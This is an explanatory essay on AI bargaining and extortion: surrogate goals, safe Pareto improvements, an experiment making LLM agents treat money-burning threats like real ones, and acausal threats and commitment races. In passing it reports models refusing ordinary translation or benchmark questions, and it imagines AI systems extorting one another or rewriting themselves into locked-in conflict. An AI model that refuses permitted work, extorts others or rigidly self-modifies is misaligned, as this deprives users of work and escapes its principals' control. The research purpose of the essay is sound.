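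Baumann thought surrogate goals were more realistic for AI systems than for people, who cannot easily change what they care about. A finance officer cannot decide to care as much about a stranger's banknotes as about her own children, so a surrogate goal in her firm's software would not protect her from a tiger kidnapping.

### A change that leaves nobody worse off

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for what they call safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how agents bargain that are certain to leave every principal at least as well off, whatever the agents would otherwise have done.

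In one example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each leaves the decision to a commission, which can send an army to demand the desert or keep the army at home for defence and yield. The countries then publicly order their commissions not to raise armies. A commission can still demand the desert, but only by sending the country's leader. The countries also order the commissions to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were a war.

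| Who demands the desert | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions must assume without armies | True payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Aliceland only | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Bobbesia only | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they have no reason to bargain differently. If they would have gone to war, they now send two leaders to argue in the desert, which is worth 1 to each country instead of −3. Every other result stays the same.

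Neither country needs to know how likely war was. If each commission happens to demand the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, they clash in one of every 16 games on average. The new orders then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

The improvement depends on the commissions acting on a number they may know is false. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest paying them according to the false numbers, so that a commission really does lose if its leader clashes with the other side's. Each order must also apply only if the other country gives the same order, because a country without an army loses 5 if its neighbour has one.

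An extortionist is unlikely to sign an agreement of this kind. But Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that in some games one player can bring about a safe Pareto improvement alone, by changing its own representative's instructions. The firm would use a surrogate goal in this way, changing how its agent responds and leaving the stranger to choose his threat. Where both sides use programs and are willing to cooperate, *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes another method. Each program computes what it would have done by default, and if the two would have clashed, both switch to an outcome that is better for everyone.

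### Language models and burning money

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can treat a threat to burn money like a threat to harm their user. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they checked and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, it threatens to spend money spreading rumours about his restaurant if he refuses. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also has a third version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas, which the agent should ignore.

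GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus each answered every scenario 20 times. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, which would have made the test trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore told the models to ignore threats that would not harm the user and to give in when refusing would be far worse than paying. The results don't show how the models respond to extortion without these instructions.

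The simplest of the four methods was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to treat the burning of $1,000 like $1,000 spent on harming the user. The second was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples. Oesterheld and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 69 of the scenarios, using responses to ordinary threats as the model answers for surrogate ones, and tested it on the other 32. (Some versions used GPT-4's responses, but GPT-3.5 learned better from its own.)

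The third method divides the work into three steps, each with a fresh prompt that contains only what the model needs for that step. In one of the paper's examples, a bestselling author says he will burn $500,000 unless his publisher adds $300,000 to his promotion budget.

1. **Detect.** The model reads the story and decides whether anyone is threatening to burn his own money. Here the author is.
2. **Translate.** The model rewrites the story with an ordinary threat that would cost the author the same amount. He now threatens to leave the publisher, and everything else stays as it was.
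3. **Respond.** The model reads only the rewritten story and decides whether the publisher should give in. The system applies that decision to the original threat.

If the model finds no such threat in the first step, the original text goes straight to the third step. The fourth method was the same, except that Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned a model to do the translating.

They then compared how often a model gave in to each surrogate threat with how often it had given in to the matching ordinary threat. Fine-tuning matched the original rates most closely, the three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The simple prompt may have done worse because it had to override the standing instruction to ignore harmless threats. With the three-step method, GPT-3.5 refused to translate so often that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers.

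A surrogate goal should change nothing else about how an agent behaves. The simple prompt did badly on this too, noticeably changing how models responded to ordinary threats. With fine-tuning or the three steps, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Oesterheld and colleagues also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, for example in an accident or a work of art. An agent that rushed to save the money in these cases would waste its principal's resources.

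| Method | Approximate change in behaviour when there is no threat |
|---|---|
| Three steps | 1–5 percentage points at most, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, model reasons in writing first | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | 9 points |
| Simple prompt, model answers at once | More than 10 points |

Fine-tuning and the three steps had little or no effect on scores in tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt sharply lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores, apparently because the model refused more questions, but it did not lower GPT-4's. However, it made GPT-4 refuse far more often to say whether it agreed with statements about goals and values.

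Today's models follow complicated instructions much better than these three did, so a simple prompt might now work. But a better model is also more likely to notice that burning a stranger's money doesn't harm its user.

### What the responding model must not know

Oesterheld and colleagues use separate prompts partly because a model that knows a refusal won't harm its user has a good reason to refuse. They also say that explaining surrogate goals might lead the model to answer in the style of a game theory text.

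The harmless target stops working if the agent refuses threats against it even slightly more often than it refuses real ones. In the earlier model, the threatener has an expected gain of 47 from threatening to publish the files if the agent pays 60% of the time. If the agent pays only 50% of the time when he threatens to burn money, his expected gain from that threat is 35, so he threatens to publish the files instead. The firm can't fix this by letting him burn less, because he would gain only 45 even if carrying out the harmless threat cost him nothing.

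A capable model might suspect that the story it is reading is a translation, especially if its training data included papers on this method. But if the model can't tell which stories are translations, its suspicion would make it refuse real and translated threats equally often, so the threatener would still have no reason to prefer a real one.

The three steps restrict information, whereas the split between negotiator and controller restricts authority. The negotiator may have full details of the theft but cannot pay, while the responding model decides whether to pay but isn't told that the threat is harmless. Either restriction can fail. Payment becomes more likely if the negotiator forwards the stranger's email to the finance officer, and less likely if the translation accidentally mentions burning banknotes. Both mistakes give the stranger a reason to threaten publication.

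Authority is probably easier to withhold, because an administrator can check a list of permissions, but it is hard to be sure that a piece of text contains no clue. The three steps also depend on two judgements that a language model makes before the decision. If the model misses a surrogate threat in the first step, it will treat the threat in the third step as a stranger's offer to burn his own money, and ignore it.

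### What each design costs when a threat is made

The earlier model also shows who bears the loss when things go wrong. As before, the demand is 100, publication costs the firm 400, and carrying out either threat costs the threatener 20.

| Design | Threatener's expected gain | Firm's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Undivided agent | +47 | 220 |
| Agent with a surrogate goal, threat to burn money | +47 | 60 |
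| Split (r = 0.3, c = 0.5), threat made anyway | −7 | 355 |
| Split, threat deterred | 0 | 0 |

With a surrogate goal, the firm loses only what its agent pays, and the threatener bears the whole cost of a failed threat. On these numbers, a split must deter about 83% of threats to cost the firm less than a surrogate goal that deters none.

The two designs also have different results when the threatener doesn't believe in them. If he doubts the surrogate goal, he threatens to publish the files, and the agent responds as it would have without that goal. Baumann points out that this is no worse than the original situation. If he doubts the split, the firm loses 355 instead of the 220 it would lose with an undivided agent.

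But a surrogate goal is harder to prove. The threatener has to believe that the agent gives in to both kinds of threat equally often, and he learns little from one refusal, because the agent would also refuse 40% of real threats. To detect a fall from 60% to 50% reliably, he would need to watch nearly 400 threats of each kind. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that rest on promises whose breach others can detect by watching the game, such as a promise never to take a certain action. A promise to give in 60% of the time is harder to check.

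He could inspect the agent's software instead. With the three-step method, he would mainly need to check that the translations are accurate and that the same model responds to both kinds of threat. But if the firm gave him a copy of that model, he could test demands on it privately until he found one that always worked.

A threatener has little reason to object to a surrogate goal, since his expected gain is still 47, but the split takes that gain away. Baumann warns that people who lose out from a defence may punish those who adopt it, and would target what the adopters really care about. A gang might publish the files of the first few firms with splits, even at a loss, to discourage others. Baumann suggests that adopting a surrogate goal before any defence that threateners would resent may help, so that the punishment also falls on something harmless.

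Other people have more reason to object, because surrogate goals keep extortion profitable, and the police and the gang's next victims would prefer that the firm did not finance it. But a surrogate goal doesn't push threats towards other firms, since the first firm remains as good a target as before. The stranger also doesn't need to look for the finance officer, because the agent that receives his demand can pay it.

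### Objections and replies

Once threateners have switched to threatening to burn money, the firm's directors may wonder why they are still paying. If the agent refused these threats, the firm would save 60 each time, but threateners who expected refusal would go back to threatening publication. The danger is again renegotiation, and the remedy is to fix how the agent responds before any threat arrives. Knowing that refusals would be harmless, the directors might also choose a tougher agent from the start. They would have to resist doing so, and outsiders would find it difficult to check that they had.

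Another difficulty, which Baumann considers in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, is that the threatener may have private information about what each threat would cost him. Suppose the firm thinks publication would cost the stranger 20, but he has found a safer way to publish that costs only 10. He then expects to gain 51 by threatening publication and 47 by threatening to burn 20, so he threatens publication.

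The firm could treat burning 8 as equivalent to publication, which would make burning the better threat again. But this would also make extortion more attractive, because the stranger would find a threat worthwhile at a 12% chance of payment, compared with 21% when he had to burn 20. Baumann sees this as a trade-off between deflecting more threats and weakening one's bargaining position, and he later modeled it mathematically in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019).

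Baumann also noticed a conflict between two of his requirements. People judge what an agent cares about partly by its actions. They can see that an agent cares about the firm's files if it often acts to protect them, but it won't seem to care about burning money if it ignores it whenever nobody is making a threat. The better the three-step method does on the 1,216 scenarios without threats, the harder it will be to convince people that the agent cares about burning money. Baumann replies that designers may be able to make an AI system's goals visible in other ways, so that it doesn't have to waste resources demonstrating them.

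Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who independently considered a similar idea, argued that an agent with a surrogate goal would not want to keep it. Once Alice cares about platinum spheres, threats to make them are as bad for her as death threats were, so she has a reason to delete the new goal or protect it with another surrogate. Baumann replies that she could commit herself to making no further changes, for instance by caring about keeping her new goals, though he isn't sure this is satisfactory. The objection is weaker against the three-step method, because the responding model never acquires a new goal and only answers a question about an ordinary threat.

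The two sides may also disagree about which harmless threat to use. The stranger would like burning $1,000 to count as much as publication, while the firm would like to require him to burn nearly $20,000. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) examined this problem in randomly generated games, 50,000 of each size. Letting the players pay each other made safe Pareto improvements available much more often, but it also tended to make it harder to agree on one, because the players could argue over how to share the gains.

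A threat may also put pressure on several people at once. If the stolen files contain customers' medical records, the stranger can demand money from both the firm and the customers by threatening to publish them. A threat to burn money would put pressure only on the firm, so he may prefer to threaten publication. Baumann proposes that everyone choose surrogate goals that overlap in the same way as their real ones, but he admits that this would be very hard to coordinate.

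Stolen files cause a further problem that ScamCo's rumours do not. A thief who publishes the files has used up his leverage, but one who burns $20,000 still has the files and can come back with a new demand. The firm must also make sure its agent responds only to people who could have carried out the real threat. Otherwise anyone with $20,000 can threaten the firm without breaking in.

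## Threateners who predict the system without contacting it

Some writers on decision theory have considered threats that need no message, because the target predicts what the threatener will do. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) calls interactions "acausal" when agents influence each other without communication or any other causal action. In acausal trade, each of two agents works out what the other would like and does it, expecting the same in return, so both gain (LessWrong, *acausal trade*). An acausal threat uses the same kind of prediction for extortion.

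### A threat that nobody sends

In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has, though this would cost her $500. She tells Bob she will press it unless he sends her $1,000. To make the threat acausal, suppose instead that Alice says nothing, and that she and Bob have each left their decisions to a computer program that the other side can predict.

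Bob's program works out that Alice's program will press the button at midnight unless $1,000 has arrived, so it sends the money. Alice set her program up this way because she predicted that Bob's would work this out and pay. If she had predicted that it would keep the money, she would not have set her program to press the button, since pressing it costs her $500 and brings in nothing.

The threat works only if all of the following are true:

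- Alice can predict whether Bob's program will pay.
- Bob's program can work out what Alice wants and what will happen if she doesn't get it.
- Bob's program is able to pay, and would do so for this reason.
- Alice's program really will press the button if no money comes. If it is bluffing, an accurate prediction will reveal that.

Some people worry that a future AI could extort them in this way. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* argues that such threats don't work on humans, who can't model a future AI in nearly enough detail. It quotes Yudkowsky, who noted in 2014 that an AI would gain nothing by carrying out the threat after its victim had decided, and would prefer to be believed without using any resources on the threat. But he thought two AI agents that knew each other very well might overcome a similar lack of trust to cooperate. One commenter agreed about humans but worried about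 what happens once advanced AI exists.

These writers discuss prediction and commitment in general, not negotiators that cannot pay, so the claims below about the split are inferences, except those with a named source.

### What an accurate predictor sees

Suppose Bob divides his program into a negotiator that reads messages and a controller that holds the $10,000. If Alice can predict the whole system, he doesn't need a bank's statement or an auditor to convince her that the negotiator cannot pay. An ordinary threatener must be about 87% sure that the split is real before it deters him, but Alice would already know whether it is. For the same reason, Bob would gain nothing by claiming a split he hadn't made.

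But Bob can't be sure that Alice will look at his program. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) compares simulating another player to paying for that player to make a commitment. The simulated player doesn't know whether anyone is observing the commitment, because the observer decides how often to look. If a simulation costs more than Alice expects to gain from it, she may instead guess what programs like Bob's usually do.

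A threatener who accurately predicts the negotiator's behavior also predicts what would happen after it failed to pay. An administrator might restore its access to the money, or a director might have staff invent a consultant as cover for the payment.

A predictor can be harder to deter than an ordinary extortionist. In the earlier model, a split with r = 0.3 and c = 0.5 deterred the threatener because only 15% of firms using it would pay and he didn't know which ones. A perfect predictor knows, so out of 1,000 such firms he threatens only the 150 that would pay and gains 95 from each. The split still helps, since 600 of 1,000 undivided agents would have paid, but it no longer deters him completely.

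The predictor doesn't have to be very accurate. If he is right 60% of the time, both about firms that would pay and about firms that would refuse, about 21% of the firms he threatens will pay, which is just enough to make his threats profitable. If he is right 90% of the time, he threatens 220 firms, of which 135 pay, and he publishes the files of the 85 that refuse.

A firm that would certainly refuse can still be harmed if a threatener wrongly predicts that it will pay. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes an agent called Fiona who receives a blackmail demand for $1,000. If she is the kind of agent that pays, she is always blackmailed and loses $1,000. If she is the kind that refuses, there is a 0.09% chance that the blackmailer wrongly expects her to pay. Refusing costs her $900 on average, so each mistake must cost her $1 million. She refuses even after receiving the demand,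 because being an agent that would pay attracts blackmail.

Fiona's choice is close. If a policy of paying always brings a threat, refusing loses less on average as long as the chance of suffering the harm anyway is below the demand divided by the damage. This limit is 0.1% for Fiona, 10% for Bob and 25% for the firm in the earlier model. The larger the harm is relative to the demand, the more accurate the predictor has to be for refusing to be the better policy.

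### Does a delegate gain from having fewer options?

In the LessWrong discussion of gwillen's pizza order, one commenter objected that an ideal reasoner gains nothing from lacking authority, writing that the delegate's advantage "can't be an equilibrium of a completed timeless decision theory with reflective consistency". The commenter appears to have been Yudkowsky, since a later comment refers to the objection as "Eliezer's point". Timeless decision theory is his proposal for how agents should choose when others can predict them. An agent is reflectively consistent if it does not want to replace its own way of making decisions.

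Yudkowsky asked why such an agent wouldn't just rewrite its code so that it never haggled. A user called MixedNut asked whether he was forgetting that humans can't modify themselves much. Another commenter agreed that they can't, but said this hardly weakens the argument, because a person can decline to haggle without modifying himself. The commenter who had compared cashiers with owners added that rewriting code would help only if other people could tell the new code was real.

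Other replies treated delegation as a way of rewriting one's own code. One commenter noted that a company has no source code, but can get the same effect by having customers deal with an employee who isn't allowed to negotiate. Another thought that handing negotiations to an agent with different code was equivalent to rewriting one's own, provided the agent couldn't communicate with its principal on demand. He considered it an advantage that the principal could always revoke the agent later.

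Bob's freedom to dismiss his negotiator is a weakness against someone who can predict his behavior. If he would dismiss the negotiator and pay as soon as he felt threatened, Alice can predict this and make the threat.

The argument about belief does not apply to a threatener who predicts accurately, so Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger in that case. If Bob's program would have refused anyway, perhaps because it follows a suitable decision theory, taking away its power to pay doesn't change Alice's prediction. If it would have paid, taking away that power helps only if it changes what the whole system does.

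### A controller that needs no messenger

The purchasing firm had its negotiator send only request forms so that threats wouldn't reach the controller. This doesn't work if the controller can predict Alice, because it can infer her demand without a message from the negotiator. In the earlier model, r is then 1, however well the firm filters its messages.

Whether this can happen depends on the controller. A simple program that compares order numbers has no model of Alice and could not act on one. A very capable AI treasurer whose job is to foresee losses might well consider who could harm the firm and what would stop them, which would expose it to the threat.

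Forbidding the controller to simulate other programs wouldn't stop it from working out what a threatener wants. Andrew Critch, in a passage quoted in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, argues that agents can reach acausal agreements more efficiently by writing arguments or formal proofs about each other than by running simulations. Bob's controller might conclude from a few general facts that anyone with such a button would want $1,000, without running any of Alice's code.

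Bob could instead let his controller think about Alice but forbid it to pay her, though it is difficult to make sure that it obeys. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) analyses games between an attacker and a defender who has an AI helper. In some of them, the defender does worse with an informed helper than with none. The helper could avoid the damage by staying silent, but its silence isn't credible, because the helper has a reason to disclose the information once it has it. The problem goes away if the helper can commit to an uninformative policy before it learns anything.

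A controller that has predicted Alice's threat can calculate that paying her $1,000 would save $10,000. A rule against paying her is therefore useful only if nothing the controller learns can lead it to break the rule. A controller with no information about her has no such reason to pay. One that has this information but can pay only for delivered goods is also fairly safe, as long as nobody falsifies the delivery records.

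An agent can lose money to a predictor who threatens nobody. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes an honest researcher who can perfectly predict an agent from its source code. He sends the agent a message only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay him $100 million, or there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. The researcher doesn't cause the scandal, so paying him cannot prevent it. But an agent that follows evidential decision theory, which recommends whatever action would be the best news, pays him because its payment would be a sign that there is no scandal. An agent that couldn't pay would receive the message only if there was a scandal, so the message would be a useful warning.

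*Factors of extortion scenarios* considers dividing the money instead of the authority. If ten people each own $1,000 and Alice tries to extort all of them at once, each has a reason to refuse and hope the others pay. This might make giving in less attractive, but unless the ten cooperate against her, she could threaten them one at a time. The essay says the idea may not work at all.

### Choosing what to know

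*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) includes the decision not to look at a threat in a more general account of bargaining. Two AI agents want the same resource, and each bargains through a program that uses information about the other's program. For example, a program might demand everything if it can prove that the other side would give in, and otherwise insist on at least half. The bargaining starts once each agent knows which program the other has committed to.

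Before then, each agent can take three kinds of action. It can bind itself to constraints that the other agent can verify, which may mean handing its remaining decisions to a successor. It can open or close the channels through which it learns about the other agent's commitments. Or it can prepare, for example by thinking longer or developing better ways to commit.

The split between negotiator and controller resembles a verifiable constraint combined with delegation to a successor. A controller that doesn't model Alice has, in effect, closed an information channel. DiGiovanni gives a reason for closing one. Suppose an agent has a sophisticated program in mind but can't yet commit to it credibly. An opponent might rush to commit to a high demand, but only if he expects this to influence the agent. The agent closes the channel to try to show him that his commitment won't influence it. But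 the opponent may close his own channel too, and then neither side can influence the other.

The model leaves out reputation, because only two agents interact at a time, and assumes that every commitment is fully credible. It does not assume that the agents have accurate beliefs about each other before bargaining starts or that they settle on an equilibrium. So even if not looking would be a good policy against an opponent who expects it, the opponent may have committed himself while expecting something else.

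### The race to commit first

Alice might set her program to press the button unless $1,000 arrives, without first predicting whether Bob's program will pay. The split then comes too late to deter her, because she has already committed to the threat.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences will want to commit as early as possible. Such agents threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and give in to credible threats themselves, so whoever commits first can control the other. An agent commits "first" in this sense if it does so before learning of the other's commitment, regardless of which came earlier in time. Kokotajlo adds that an agent whose thoughts others can observe cannot bluff and is under constant pressure to commit before it has thought things through.

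Kokotajlo gives an example of how this could end in disaster. Two AI systems think briefly, then each modifies itself to punish anyone who bullies it. But they used different formulas for a fair division, so each regards the other's reasonable request as bullying. When they meet many years later, they are locked into war. Kokotajlo wrote that the problem might be a big one, but he wasn't certain.

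An agent may not be able to escape a commitment race just by refusing to simulate the other side until it has committed itself. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), originally argued that an agent could easily resist acausal influence this way. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument and claimed only that the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between the two sides' demands from turning into a disaster.

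Another possible solution is "updatelessness", or following the plan that seemed best before one learned the facts. But DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), argues that this doesn't remove agents' incentive to limit how much their decisions depend on each other's. A threatener has as much reason to ignore the target's refusal as the target has to ignore the threat.

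*Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious answer to who wins when a threatener, Alice, and her target, Bob, can simulate each other perfectly. Bob might refuse to pay, and Alice, predicting this, might give up. But it is just as plausible that Alice would verifiably commit to carrying out the threat and that Bob, predicting this, would pay. The essay also mentions an argument that the worse predictor may have the advantage, because the better predictor can see the other's commitments and has to respond to them.

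A third party could sometimes deter the threat. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) contains a three-player game in which one player's commitment threatens another. If the third player can commit before both of them, he can promise a response that would leave the threatener worse off than if she had made no threat, so she has no reason to make it. A bank might deter Alice from threatening Bob in this way if it had already committed to freezing and reporting any payment to her, and if freezing her account would hurt her enough.

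Committing blindly is also risky for Alice. She gains $1,000 if Bob's program pays and loses $500 if it doesn't, so a blind threat is worthwhile only if more than a third of the programs she might face would pay. She would lose money on average if too few controllers could predict such threats and would pay because of them. That risk protects Bob even if his own program is no different from the rest, but an early adopter of the split gets little of this protection.

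### The price of ignorance, and the designer

If Alice commits to her threat anyway, Bob loses $10,000. A program that had examined her behavior could have saved him $9,000 of that. A controller that knows nothing about outsiders also lacks much useful information unrelated to extortion. For example, a purchasing firm wants to know if its steel supplier is close to bankruptcy, so that it can order from another supplier before deliveries stop. A controller banned from modelling suppliers couldn't predict the bankruptcy.

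The firm could limit the damage by giving the forecasting to a separate component that can recommend larger stocks, a second supplier or better locks but cannot pay. The controller would receive only the resulting orders. This split has the same weakness as the one between negotiator and controller, because a forecaster that has worked out what Alice wants might recommend an order that gives it to her. Someone would have to check its recommendations without being told about the threat behind them.

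Alice may also ignore Bob's software and aim her threat at whoever designs it. She could set her program to press the button if Bob builds a controller that cannot pay. A designer who predicted this might leave the controller able to pay, and Alice would have won before Bob's program first ran. Having someone else design the controller doesn't help if Alice can influence that person in the same way.

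The designer is safest if he would choose the split whatever Alice did. A firm that keeps payment details away from its negotiator to prevent fraud has a reason that doesn't depend on Alice, though it might reconsider if it predicted a large enough threat. A human designer is also somewhat protected because he probably can't predict Alice's program well enough for her threat to influence him. An AI system that designed the controller might be able to predict it that well.
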